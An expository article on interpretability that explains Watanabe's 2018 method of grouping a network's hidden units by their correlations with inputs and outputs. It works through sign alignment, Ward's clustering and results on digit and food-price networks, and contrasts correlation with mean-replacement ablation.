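# Explaining groups of hidden units by their correlations with inputs and outputs

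## What would it mean to explain a group of hidden units?

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a layered network, the simplest kind, the numbers pass through one or more intermediate layers between input and output. Each number the network receives is an input dimension, and each number it returns is an output dimension. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, an input dimension is the brightness of one pixel and an output dimension is the score for one digit. The network that Watanabe (2018) trained in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* had 196 input dimensions, one for each pixel of a 14 by 14 image, and ten output dimensions, one for each digit.

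Between the two lie the hidden units. A hidden unit is a number that the network computes on the way: it multiplies each value in the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ik}$ and bias $b_k$, hidden unit $k$ in the first hidden layer takes the value

$$h_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ik}\,x_i + b_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

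The sigmoid curve σ maps every sum to a number between 0 and 1, though many networks use other curves. The value $h_k$ is the unit's activity on that input. Later layers repeat the step with activities in place of inputs, and the last layer gives the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. It does not assign any hidden unit a specific function, so what a particular unit contributes has to be worked out afterwards.

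The usual raw material for finding out is the unit's activity over a dataset. Run 5,000 images through the network, as many as Watanabe trained on, and every hidden unit yields a list of 5,000 activities. Every pixel and every digit score yields a list of the same length. The Pearson correlation compares two such lists, $a$ and $b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)(b_n-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n-\bar b)^2}}$$

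The bars stand for averages over the dataset. The numerator is positive when $a$ and $b$ tend to be above their averages on the same examples, and the denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and +1. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1 on four images, and a unit has activity 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on them. The correlation is then $0.4/\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.89.

When $r$ is +1, plotting one list against the other gives points on a rising straight line. When $r$ is −1, the points lie on a falling straight line. When $r$ is 0, no sloping line fits the points better than a flat one, though the two quantities may still be related in some other way. Because of the rescaling, $r$ doesn't measure how much either quantity varies, so a unit whose activity only ranges from 0.500 to 0.501 can correlate perfectly with a pixel. If a unit's activity never changes, its correlation with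 anything is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

### Why groups, and which groups

The simplest reason to describe groups of units is that there are fewer groups than units. Single units are also hard to describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts that researchers who studied networks unit by unit found many "polysemantic" units, which respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. A unit that is active for both cat faces and car bonnets, for example, has no simple description. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) argues that if a network has split its task into sub-tasks, each carried out by its own set of units, then those sets are the level at which a person could understand what the network does.

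The case against explaining single units is not settled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that hidden units in language models form as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that re-express activity as a combination of a few learned features) extract from the same models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice between unit and group as a hypothesis to test, and cite evidence on both sides. Experimenters could still read task variables from the population in the prefrontal cortex after leaving out the individually selective neurons, which favours groups. But others have found single interpretable units in artificial networks whose manipulation alters the model's behaviour.

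A researcher who chooses to explain groups must still decide which units belong together. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) sort the existing methods into two families. Structural methods use the weights to find groups of units with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to other parts of the network. Some other methods that use the weights group units with similar connections to the neighbouring layers. Functional methods use the activities to find groups of units that behave alike over a dataset. Structural grouping needs no data after training, whereas functional grouping depends on which examples the researcher runs through the network.

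*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) groups hidden units by their weights. It applies a standard clustering algorithm to the matrix of weights leading into a hidden layer and sorts the layer's units into four sets. The algorithm returns four sets even if the weights don't fall into four blocks, and only some of the trained networks had pronounced blocks. *FlowGenesis* (2026) groups units by activity instead. It defines the distance between two units as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between their activities, and merges near neighbours into at most five groups. Hod and colleagues used both methods on the same networks, linking two units by either the absolute value of the weight that joins them or the square of the rank correlation between their activities.

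The squaring changes how negatively correlated units are treated. Two units that are exact mirror images, one high whenever the other is low, have ρ = −1. The FlowGenesis rule puts them at distance 2, the maximum, while the rule of Hod and colleagues gives them the strongest possible link. The choice between the rules depends on whether one wants to count a unit and its negative as equivalent, which can't be determined from the network itself.

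One family of methods also cannot replace the other. Lange and colleagues cite experiments by Béna and Goodman in which parts of a network did not always process information separately, even when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

### Three things that "role" can mean

Once we have a group of hidden units, however it was formed, we can ask what it does. Researchers have answered this question with at least three kinds of fact.

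One way to explain a group of hidden units is to say which inputs make its activities high and which make them low. Most written descriptions of hidden units do this. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the aim of such a description as a readable approximation to the function from the input to the unit's activity, which does not involve the network's output.

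We can also explain a group of hidden units by how its activity correlates with the network's outputs. For example, if a group tends to be active on images for which the network gives a high score to "6", its activity and that score are correlated over the dataset. We measure this correlation while the network runs without intervention.

The remaining question is what would change if somebody altered the group. This depends on each unit's causal effect, which is the change in the output when the unit's activity is changed and the input is held fixed. Two hidden units can have the same correlations but different causal effects. Suppose two units have identical incoming weights and biases. They then have the same activity on every image, and so the same correlation with every pixel and every digit score. If the first unit's weight to the score for "6" is 5 and all of the second unit's outgoing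 weights are 0, increasing the first unit's activity raises the score for "6", but increasing the second's has no effect on the output.

Large models show the same gap. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks units inside a language model by two scores. The first is how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops when the experimenter suppresses the unit. The second, which requires no intervention on the model, is how much knowing the unit's activity reduces uncertainty about which of two classes an example belongs to. The rankings can disagree because, as the paper correctly explains, the two scores measure different properties of the unit's activity.

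The most common way to find the causal effects of hidden units is to disable them in a trained network and see what changes. This method is called removal, ablation, knockout or lesioning. In the terms of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. It takes a separate experiment to test whether the component is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

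"Disabling" a hidden unit can mean different things, because the unit always has some value and the experimenter has to choose one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the two usual choices, which are to set the activity to zero or to fix it at its average over the training data. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that these can give very different results. He gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked out twelve units whose zeroing hurt its performance most. Setting all twelve to zero cut the model's margin (the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong answer) by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random units had almost no effect. But when he replaced the same twelve activities with their averages over other questions about capitals, the margin did not change. The activities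 hardly varied from question to question; they typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and he found no sign that the signal contained information specific to Paris.

So "removing these units does damage" and "these units carry the information about this question" are separate claims, and the choice of replacement value determines which one an experiment tests. A correlation measures only variation around an average, so it does not detect a constant contribution, no matter how much the output depends on it.

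Even a clear causal effect may not show what operation a group of hidden units performs. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs. Several accounts of the operation can predict the same damage, so an experimenter has to look for interventions for which their predictions differ.

### Reading roles from connections

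The work that led to describing groups by correlations first grouped units by their weights. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, wanted to simplify a trained network into a few groups per layer, with a few thick links between them. Standard methods for finding communities in a network look for sets with many links inside and few links outside. These methods fail here because units in the same layer have no links to each other. Watanabe and colleagues therefore grouped units that have similar links to the neighbouring layers, as one might group two people who have never met but know the same people.

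The procedure starts during training, with a penalty on the size of the weights that drives superfluous ones towards zero. Afterwards a threshold ξ turns every weight into a yes or a no: a connection exists if the absolute value of the weight is at least ξ. A statistical model then supposes that each group $c$ has its own probabilities $\tau_{c,i}$ of receiving a connection from unit $i$ in the layer before, and $\tau'_{c,j}$ of sending one to unit $j$ in the layer after. If $\pi_c$ is the share of units in group $c$, the probability that unit $k$ belongs there is

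$$q_{k,c} \;\propto\; \pi_c \prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{ik}} \prod_j {\tau'_{c,j}}^{B_{kj}}$$

where $A_{ik}$ and $B_{kj}$ are 1 for a surviving connection and 0 otherwise. An iterative algorithm alternates between estimating these memberships and re-estimating the probabilities, and each unit ends up in its likeliest group.

A second threshold, ζ, draws the map. For a group of $l_a$ units and a group of $l_b$ units in adjacent layers, count the surviving connections $l_{a,b}$ and divide by the number of possible ones. In the basic version of the rule, the groups get a link if

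$$r_{a,b} = \frac{l_{a,b}}{l_a\, l_b} \ge \zeta$$

A group's role is then whatever one reaches by following its links back to the inputs and forward to the outputs.

The method worked well when the correct division was known in advance. Watanabe and colleagues built three separate small networks with 15 units in each layer, then trained one network with 45 units per layer on their merged data. The method divided this network back into three. When they added random links between the three original networks, the method still recovered the division almost correctly with up to seven extra links and began to fail at eight.

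Their practical example used statistics on Japanese municipalities, with 24 input dimensions, 18 output dimensions and five groups per layer, a number they fixed beforehand. They concluded from the links that the network inferred births, deaths, marriages, divorces and unemployment from inputs such as the number of households and the number of people moving away. Two hidden groups had links only from the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives, and only to various counts of households.

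These readings are plausible, but it is hard to know what would count against them. Nearly every such figure is larger in a larger town, so many inputs could have served equally well. Watanabe and colleagues had found that, on synthetic data with independent inputs, networks that divided more clearly into groups also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.58 over 300 training runs). The correlation weakened as the inputs became more dependent, to −0.014 at one of the settings with the strongest dependence. On the municipal data it was −0.028.

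The map also omits the sign of each weight, because it uses absolute values. A link therefore doesn't show whether a group raises or lowers an output, and two routes that cancel each other out both make the group look important.

A year later, in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino singled out the threshold for links, ζ, as a weakness. They report that the final structure changes greatly with its setting, that this leads to different conclusions about what each group does, and that nobody knows the best setting. For example, a group of four units and a group of five have 20 possible connections between them. If six survive, the ratio is 0.30, so the groups are linked at ζ = 0.30 but not at ζ = 0.31. The 2017 procedure also worked backwards from the output, deleting from the map any group with no outgoing link. Losing one link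 near the output could therefore remove a whole chain of earlier groups, even though the trained network was exactly the same.

Tracing links also could not show how strongly a group depended on an input or how much it contributed to an output. The 2018 paper therefore measured both by fixing values at their averages and recording how much the results changed. This method requires no threshold for links, but it gives only sizes, not signs. Later that year, Watanabe used correlations to recover the signs and defined each correlation as an "effect", although computing one doesn't involve changing the network.

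## How is a group's correlation profile computed?

An experiment from April 2018 shows why the missing signs mattered. Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to recognize ten kinds of line diagram in images of 20 by 20 pixels. The scores for two of the diagrams, "Face" and "Two lines", both depended on the pixels at the top centre of the image. Those pixels are coloured in an average "Two lines" image and blank in an average "Face" image. Presumably colour there raised the "Two lines" score and lowered the "Face" score, but the measure could not confirm this because it gave only the size of each dependence. Watanabe and colleagues also found several groups in the same layer with much the same role. They suggested measuring each unit separately and then grouping units with similar measurements.

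Watanabe took up both points in October 2018 with a four-step procedure. It computes a list of correlations for every hidden unit, flips the signs of some lists, repeatedly merges units with similar lists into larger groups, and treats each group's average list as its role.

### A profile for each unit

Watanabe's Definition 1 sets the "effect" of input dimension $i$ on hidden unit $k$ equal to the Pearson correlation between the two over all the data samples. Definition 2 does the same for hidden unit $k$ and output dimension $j$. If $r$ stands for the correlation, then

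$$v^{\text{in}}_{ik} = r(x_i, h_k), \qquad v^{\text{out}}_{kj} = r(h_k, y_j)$$

Definition 3 joins these numbers into one list per unit, with the $i_0$ input dimensions first and the $j_0$ output dimensions after them:

$$v_k = \big[\,v^{\text{in}}_{1k}, \dots, v^{\text{in}}_{i_0 k},\; v^{\text{out}}_{k1}, \dots, v^{\text{out}}_{k j_0}\,\big]$$

Watanabe calls this list the unit's feature vector, but "correlation profile" is more descriptive. In the digit network, the list has 206 entries, 196 for the pixels and ten for the digit scores.

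Watanabe chose these definitions to find out whether raising an input raises or lowers a unit's activity, and whether raising that activity raises or lowers an output. However, a correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together in the data.

The $y_j$ in Definition 2 is the network's own output, not the correct answer. (Watanabe also uses $y$ for the correct answer when describing how the network learns.) If the network gives a badly written 0 a high score for "6", we use that high score to compute the correlations, so a profile reflects the network's mistakes too. In a network that makes few mistakes, correlations with the correct labels would be nearly the same.

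A small example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Let $s$, $n$ and $e$ be independent random quantities, each with variance 1. A network receives three inputs:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_3 = s + 0.5e$$

Each of the three hidden units copies one input without a sigmoid, so $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $h_3 = x_3$. The output is $y = h_1 - h_2 = s$. We can think of $s$ as a signal and $n$ as noise that the network subtracts.

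The variables $h_1$ and $x_3$ share only $s$, so their covariance is 1. Their variances are 2 and 1.25, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.25}$, or about 0.63. The other entries follow in the same way.

| Hidden unit | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| $h_2$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0.63 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

The unit with the highest output correlation is $h_3$, even though $y = h_1 - h_2$ does not contain it.

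### Aligning the signs

Two units may have exactly opposite profiles, $v_1 = -v_2$. Watanabe considers it natural to say that such units have the same role. For example, one unit might be high on images of a 6 and raise the score for "6", while the other is low on images of a 6 and lowers that score when it is high. An image of a 6 then leads to a higher score for "6" through either unit.

To make mirror images count as alike, Watanabe flips the signs of some profiles before grouping. The rule uses the cosine similarity of two profiles, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the profiles are proportional, −1 when one is a negative multiple of the other, and 0 when they are at right angles. The algorithm picks a hidden unit $k$ at random and adds up its similarities to all the others:

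$$S_k = \sum_{l \neq k} \frac{v_k \cdot v_l}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_l\|}$$

If $S_k$ is negative, the algorithm replaces $v_k$ by $-v_k$. It then picks another unit and repeats this step, 5,000 times in both of Watanabe's experiments. Flipping $v_k$ changes $S_k$ to $-S_k$ without affecting the similarities between other units, so each flip raises the total similarity over all pairs by $2|S_k|$.

In the three-unit example, the algorithm flips no profiles because the similarities are all positive: 0.75 between $h_1$ and $h_2$, 0.83 between $h_1$ and $h_3$, and 0.25 between $h_2$ and $h_3$. If the second unit computed $-x_2$ instead, and the output added it rather than subtracting it, the network would still compute the same function, but the second profile would become (−0.71, −1, 0 | 0), where the bar separates inputs from outputs. Its similarities to the other two would sum to −0.99, so the algorithm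 would flip it, restoring the profile in the table.

There is a good argument for treating the two versions as equivalent. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the exact case for networks whose units use the tanh curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Reversing the signs of all the weights into such a unit and all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Watanabe's networks use the sigmoid, for which, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out, no rescaling of this kind works. But a slightly larger adjustment does. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, a unit with outgoing weight $w$ contributes

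$$w\,\sigma(z) = w - w\,\sigma(-z)$$

to the next layer. One can therefore reverse the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, add $w$ to the bias of each unit that receives its activity, and have the same network. Watanabe's training penalty depends on the absolute sizes of the weights and ignores the biases, so the training objective has the same value for both versions. Whether a unit ends up high or low for a 6 is then largely an accident of its starting weights.

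The argument does not carry over to the ReLU curve, which many networks use. A ReLU unit's activity equals its weighted sum when that sum is positive and is zero otherwise. If we reverse the signs of its incoming weights and bias, the unit becomes active on exactly those examples where its activity was zero, and no change to its outgoing weights and the next layer's biases can compensate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists only rescaling by positive factors as a symmetry of ReLU units. Aligning signs in a ReLU network therefore assumes, without support from a sign symmetry, that mirror-image profiles indicate the same role.

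Alignment loses information even where it is justified. Flipping a profile reverses the signs of both its input and output correlations, so the product of any input correlation and any output correlation stays the same. We can therefore still tell that dark pixels in a certain place go with a higher score for "6", but not whether the unit's activity is high or low when those pixels are dark. A group whose profile is positive for 6-shaped pixels and for the score "6" may contain some units that are active on images of a 6 and others that are inactive on them. A record of which profiles were flipped would solve this for single units, but the group's average profile does not contain that record. The overall sign is also arbitrary, since flipping every profile leaves all the similarities unchanged.

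The algorithm can also miss the best alignment because it flips one unit at a time. Suppose that ten units share one profile, ten others share another, and the similarity between the two profiles is −0.85. The profiles are nearly opposite, so we would want to flip one set. But each unit has a similarity of 1 to nine others and −0.85 to ten, so its sum is positive (9 − 8.5 = 0.5) and the algorithm doesn't flip it. The total similarity over all pairs stays at 5, although flipping one whole set would raise it to 175.

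Watanabe checked the alignment by comparing the trees of groups with and without it, and found that merged groups differed less after alignment. This is roughly what must happen, because the algorithm makes profiles point in similar directions. The check shows that the algorithm did its job, but not whether the aligned groups correspond better to anything in the network.

### Merging units into groups

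With the signs aligned, Watanabe applies a standard technique from statistics, Ward's method. It starts with every hidden unit in a group of its own and merges two groups at a time until one group is left. At each stage it measures how much the profiles vary within groups by the error sum of squares:

$$\text{ESS} = \sum_m \Big( \sum_{k \in C_m} \|v_k\|^2 - \frac{1}{|C_m|} \Big\| \sum_{k \in C_m} v_k \Big\|^2 \Big)$$

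Here $C_m$ is the $m$-th group and $|C_m|$ the number of units in it. The expression in the outer brackets is the sum of squared distances from the group's profiles to their average. It is zero for a single unit, and it grows as a group takes in profiles that differ. Ward's method always makes the merge that increases the ESS least. For groups $A$ and $B$ with average profiles $\bar v_A$ and $\bar v_B$, the increase is

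$$\Delta\text{ESS} = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\, \|\bar v_A - \bar v_B\|^2$$

The fraction makes large groups expensive to merge. For two single units it is 1/2, and for two groups of ten it is 5.

In the three-unit example, the merging criterion is 0.40 for $h_1$ and $h_3$, 0.54 for $h_1$ and $h_2$, and 1.40 for $h_2$ and $h_3$. The pair with the lowest value, $h_1$ and $h_3$, merges first, and $h_2$ then joins them at a value of 1.16. With two groups, $h_1$ is therefore grouped with $h_3$ and $h_2$ is alone, although the output depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$.

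The merges form a tree that contains a division into every possible number of groups. This was one of Watanabe's main aims, because earlier methods made the researcher choose the number beforehand, and the result could change greatly with that choice. A person still has to decide which levels of the tree to look at. Watanabe leaves automatically selecting a few representative levels to future work.

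Every profile refers to the same inputs and outputs, so units from different layers can be compared directly and can belong to the same group. Unlike the 2017 method, this one groups units without using a threshold on the weights. Watanabe still uses a threshold to decide which connections to draw in the figures, but changing it wouldn't change the groups.

According to Watanabe, the resulting structure stays the same as long as the similarity criterion does. This is true of Ward's method, apart from ties, but may not be true of the whole procedure, because the alignment picks units at random and may produce different signs in different runs.

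Ward's method treats all entries of a profile alike, and most of them describe inputs. In the digit network, two units that differ by 0.4 on all ten digit scores have a squared distance of 1.6, while two that differ by only 0.1 on every pixel have a squared distance of 1.96. The first pair therefore counts as more similar, even though its two units relate to the output in clearly different ways. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be dark together, so the distance counts a difference in one region of the image many times.

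Ward's method also depends on the length of a profile, whereas the alignment ignores it because cosine similarity compares only directions. Two profiles with small entries are close to each other whatever their directions, since both lie near zero. Ward's method may therefore group units because they correlate weakly with everything, even if they share no role.

Similarity of profiles also differs from similarity of activity, which *FlowGenesis* uses to form groups. Two units whose activities correlate perfectly have identical profiles, but units with identical profiles can have uncorrelated activities. For example, a network might have three independent inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $a$ as its output. If one unit computes $a + bc$ and another $a - bc$, both correlate 0.71 with $a$ and with the output, and 0 with $b$ and $c$, so their profiles are identical.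 Watanabe's procedure would therefore merge them. But the correlation between their activities is 0, so the *FlowGenesis* distance between them is 1.

*Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* (2025) reports a related failure of Ward's method, used there to group the variables of a dataset rather than hidden units. The method correctly found sixteen groups of three variables in data built from the logical operation AND. It failed on data built from XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. No two variables in those data correlate with each other, so the correlations gave the method no information about the groups.

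The last step gives each group its role. Watanabe takes the centroid, the average of the profiles in the group:

$$\bar v_m = \frac{1}{|C_m|} \sum_{k \in C_m} v_k$$

For $h_1$ and $h_3$ the centroid is (0.82, 0.35, 0.82 | 0.80). This is the average of the units' correlations, not the correlation of their average activity. The average activity of $h_1$ and $h_3$ has a correlation of 0.87 with $y$, higher than the centroid's 0.80, because the noise in the two units is independent and partly cancels when we average them. The centroid therefore describes the group's members on average, not a single signal that the group carries as a whole.

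### The digit network

Watanabe's first experiment used 500 training images per digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the target scores were 0.99 for the correct digit and 0.01 for the others. The strength of the weight penalty was $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Watanabe then examined the tree at the levels with four, eight and sixteen groups.

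A unit can separate sets of digits perfectly and still have output correlations well below 1. If the network's scores match their targets, a unit that is high on images of a 6 and low on all others has a correlation of 1 with the score for "6" and about −0.11 with each of the other nine scores. A unit that is high on five of the digits and low on the other five has correlations of only 0.33 with the scores for the first five and −0.33 with the rest.

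At the level of four groups, Watanabe describes the centroids as follows:

| Group | Correlations with the pixels | Correlations with the digit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | black pixels in the shape of a 6, white pixels in the shape of a 7 | positive for "6", negative for "7" |
| Cluster 2 | negative in a region shaped like a 9, positive elsewhere | positive for "2" and "6", negative for "0", "4" and "9" |
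| Cluster 3 | positive for black pixels in the left part | positive for "0", "4" and "6", negative for "3" and "7" |
| Cluster 4 | a region shaped like a 0 | larger for "0" than for the other digits |

Cluster 1 shows most clearly what the signs add. An unsigned profile would have shown only that the group was related to certain pixels and to the scores for "6" and "7". The signed profile shows that the pixels of a 6 go with a higher score for "6" and a lower score for "7". Because of the alignment, though, we cannot conclude that the units in Cluster 1 are active on images of a 6, since some or all of them may be active on images of a 7.

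Cluster 2 is harder to sum up, partly because it divides at the next level into Clusters 7, 8 and 9, which have different profiles. Cluster 7 has similar input correlations to Cluster 2 and a strong correlation with the lower part of the image, and Watanabe says that it mainly affects the results for "5" and "6". Cluster 8 relates to the region shaped like a 9 but mainly affects the result for "2". Cluster 9 correlates positively with a band from the upper right to the lower left and negatively with the scores for "4" and "9". Cluster 2's positive values for "2" and "6" therefore seem to come from different units. A large group's centroid can thus differ from the profile of every unit in it.

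Cluster 8 consists of Clusters 17 and 18. Cluster 17 relates mostly to the upper part and the lower right of the image, and all its output correlations are below 0.2 in absolute value. Cluster 18 has almost the same role as Cluster 8. The centroid of Cluster 8 is the average of the centroids of Clusters 17 and 18, weighted by the number of units in each. If it nearly coincides with the centroid of Cluster 18, then either Cluster 17 has few units or its profile isn't very different from Cluster 18's. If Cluster 17 has few units, anyone who stopped at eight groups would have overlooked it.

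Watanabe's verbs for these groups, such as "captures", "uses" and "affects", all describe correlations.

### The food-price network

The second network predicted one month's Japanese consumer price indices for taro, radish and carrot from all three indices over the previous 36 months. It therefore had 108 input dimensions and three output dimensions. The official figures run from January 1970 to January 2018, which gives 541 months with a full three-year history, and Watanabe trained the network on 270 samples. Watanabe used a somewhat stronger penalty, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and examined the levels with three, six and twelve groups.

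At the level of three groups, all the clusters have much the same relation to the output. Their correlations are positive for all three vegetables, lowest for radish and highest for carrot. Their input correlations differ:

- Cluster 1 follows the seasons. Its correlations are especially high with the prices of all three vegetables one month before, and one, two and three years before.
- Cluster 2 shows little seasonal pattern. It correlates about equally with all the months, with an exception in the recent prices of radish.
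- Cluster 3 is seasonal with a different timing, and relates most strongly to the prices eight, 20 and 32 months before. None of its input correlations reaches 0.3 in absolute value.

Watanabe finds it interesting that groups with such similar outputs use different inputs. The method may explain some of this. Of the 111 entries in each profile, 108 describe inputs, so the broadest division will nearly always follow differences between inputs. The shared positive sign may also come partly from the alignment, which makes profiles point the same way as far as possible.

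If prices follow a yearly cycle, the price 12 months ago correlates with the prices 24 and 36 months ago. A unit that received only the 12-month-old price would therefore still show high correlations with the other two. The profile of Cluster 1 shows that its units vary with the season, but not which of these months' prices they depend on.

Differences between the outputs appear at the finer levels. Cluster 1 contains Clusters 16 and 17. Watanabe reads Cluster 16 as mainly predicting taro from earlier taro prices, while Cluster 17 has more even output correlations. (These cluster numbers are unrelated to those in the digit network.) Cluster 3 contains Cluster 7, which divides into Clusters 11, 12 and 13.

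Cluster 11 correlates positively with the predictions for taro and carrot and negatively with the one for radish. Among the inputs, it relates mainly to carrot prices within the last year and to taro prices five, 17 and 29 months before. Cluster 13 relates mainly to the prediction for radish. It correlates positively with the prices of all three vegetables about six, 18 and 30 months before, and negatively with those one month and one, two and three years before. The older, unsigned measure could not have shown this contrast between opposite seasons. Averaging can also hide differences within a cluster. Cluster 3, which contains Cluster 11, correlates positively with radish even though Cluster 11 correlates negatively with it.

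The output correlations of Cluster 12 are all below 0.2 in absolute value. Watanabe concludes from this that the cluster, unlike its two neighbours, "does not significantly affect the prediction result". This claim about the cluster's effect on the output is based on the size of three average correlations, and Watanabe did not test it by changing or removing the units. Cluster 17 in the digit network had equally small output correlations, but Watanabe reported them without drawing the same conclusion.

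### How Watanabe compared it with an earlier method

Between the two measures came a third paper. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, had already grouped single units by profile, using the older, unsigned measure. For unit $k$ and output dimension $j$, its value is

$$v^{\text{out}}_{kj} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(y_j^{(n)} - z_j^{(n)}\big)^2}$$

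Here $y_j^{(n)}$ is the normal output on sample $n$, $z_j^{(n)}$ is the output with the unit's activity held at its average, and $N$ is the number of samples. They rescaled the input half and the output half to run from 0 to 1 so that both would count equally. This evens out the ranges, but the food-price network would still have 108 values of one kind and three of the other.

They then put the profiles into a matrix $V$, with one row per hidden unit, and used non-negative matrix factorization to find two smaller matrices $T$ and $U$, with no negative entries, such that $TU \approx V$. Each row of $U$ is a typical profile, or "task", and each row of $T$ shows how much one unit performs each task. A unit can take part in several tasks, whereas Ward's method puts it in exactly one group at each level. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledged the method's main limit, that it does not reveal which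 range of input values leads to which range of output values.

In October Watanabe applied the factorization to the same two trained networks, with 16 groups for the digits and 12 for the food prices. The result depends on random starting values, so Watanabe ran it 10,000 times and kept the closest approximation. Watanabe then compared pictures of the results with those of the correlation profiles by eye, and judged that the factorization, the older method, captured the structure of the inputs and outputs in less detail because it ignores signs.

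The difference in sign follows from the definitions. The rest of the judgement is harder to assess because the two methods differ in more than sign. The older method measures what happens when a value is held at its average and factorizes the results, while the newer one measures correlations and merges them by Ward's method. Running Ward's method on the absolute values of the correlations could have isolated the contribution of the signs. Switching to correlations also meant losing the intervention on the network that produced the older output profile.

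Watanabe does not report removing a group to check whether the outputs named in its profile depend on it. Watanabe explains the lack of a numerical comparison by saying that nobody can define interpretability mathematically, so methods for interpreting networks cannot be ranked by it. That seems right about interpretability, but a statement such as the one about Cluster 12 is a prediction about the network, and it can be checked without defining interpretability.

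Later work has made such checks part of the method. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) groups attention heads, which are components of language models, by their joint activity, then removes a group to test whether it contributes to the model's performance. Clustering alone could not show this. Some heads may be active together because they all add a similar constant signal that the rest of the network compensates for, and removing them might even improve the output.

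Watanabe's later two-page review of this research, in Japanese (渡邊 (2024), *深層学習モデルを説明するための技術開発*), returns to the older measure. To find a group's role, it recommends quantifying which pixels strongly influence the group's activities and which recognition results the group influences, citing the mean-replacement paper of April 2018. It does not cite the correlation paper. The omission may mean little in so short a review, but the review also advises people who use an explanation method to consider when it is usable and which aspect of the model it gives information about.

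## How does a correlation differ from the effect of changing a unit?

Correlations replaced an earlier measure based on intervention. In April 2018, Watanabe and colleagues held one pixel, or all the activities in a group, at their averages and recorded how much the results changed. This method, called mean replacement, measures the effect of a change, while a correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, so a unit can score high on one and zero on the other.

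### Holding a value at its average

Let $h_k^{(n)}$ be the activity of unit $k$ on sample $n$, and $\tilde h_k^{(n)}$ its activity on the same sample when input dimension $i$ sits at its average. For a group $C$ and $N$ samples, the effect of the input on the group is

$$v^{\text{in}}_{iC} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\in C}\sum_{n}\big(h_k^{(n)}-\tilde h_k^{(n)}\big)^2}$$

The effect of the group on output $j$ has the same formula as the factorization method's measure for a single unit, except that $z_j^{(n)}$ is the output when every unit in the group is set to its average.

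Both formulas give root-mean-square changes, so a rise on one image and a fall on another don't cancel. The input formula adds the squared changes in the group's units without dividing by the number of units, so a group with four times as many equally sensitive units gets twice the value. The centroid of a group's correlation profiles is an average over its units, so it doesn't grow with the size of the group.

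The output formula is simple when the output is a weighted sum of activities. If unit $k$ enters the sum with weight $w_k$, holding it at its average changes the output by $w_k(h_k - \bar h_k)$. The root-mean-square of this change is $|w_k|$ times the standard deviation of the unit's activity, which discards the sign of the weight. A unit therefore has a large effect if its weight is large in magnitude and its activity varies.

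Watanabe and colleagues first tried the measure on a planted structure of three separate networks merged into one, similar to the structure they had used in 2017. Each group their method found depended mainly on the inputs of one planted network and mainly affected that network's outputs.

This was a fair but easy check that the formulas worked. The inputs were independent random numbers, so there was no reason for a unit in one planted network to vary with the inputs or outputs of another. Correlations would have passed the same test. The two measures give different results when the inputs or the hidden units vary together, and the planted data had no such links between the three networks.

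The measure's main limit was clear on the line diagrams. The pixels in the centre of the image mattered most for "Cross", "Ribbon" and "Face". The average "Cross" and "Ribbon" images have an X there, while the average "Face" is blank, and a large value fits either case. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledged that the method reveals which pixels the network uses together, but "we do not know how these pixels were used". Their guesses about "Face" show how little the values constrain the interpretation. They note that the average "Face" is blank at the top centre, yet they also suppose that colour in the upper region and none in the lower one might lead the network to answer "Face". Their grouping step did distinguish positive from negative weights, so the sign was lost only when they measured the roles.

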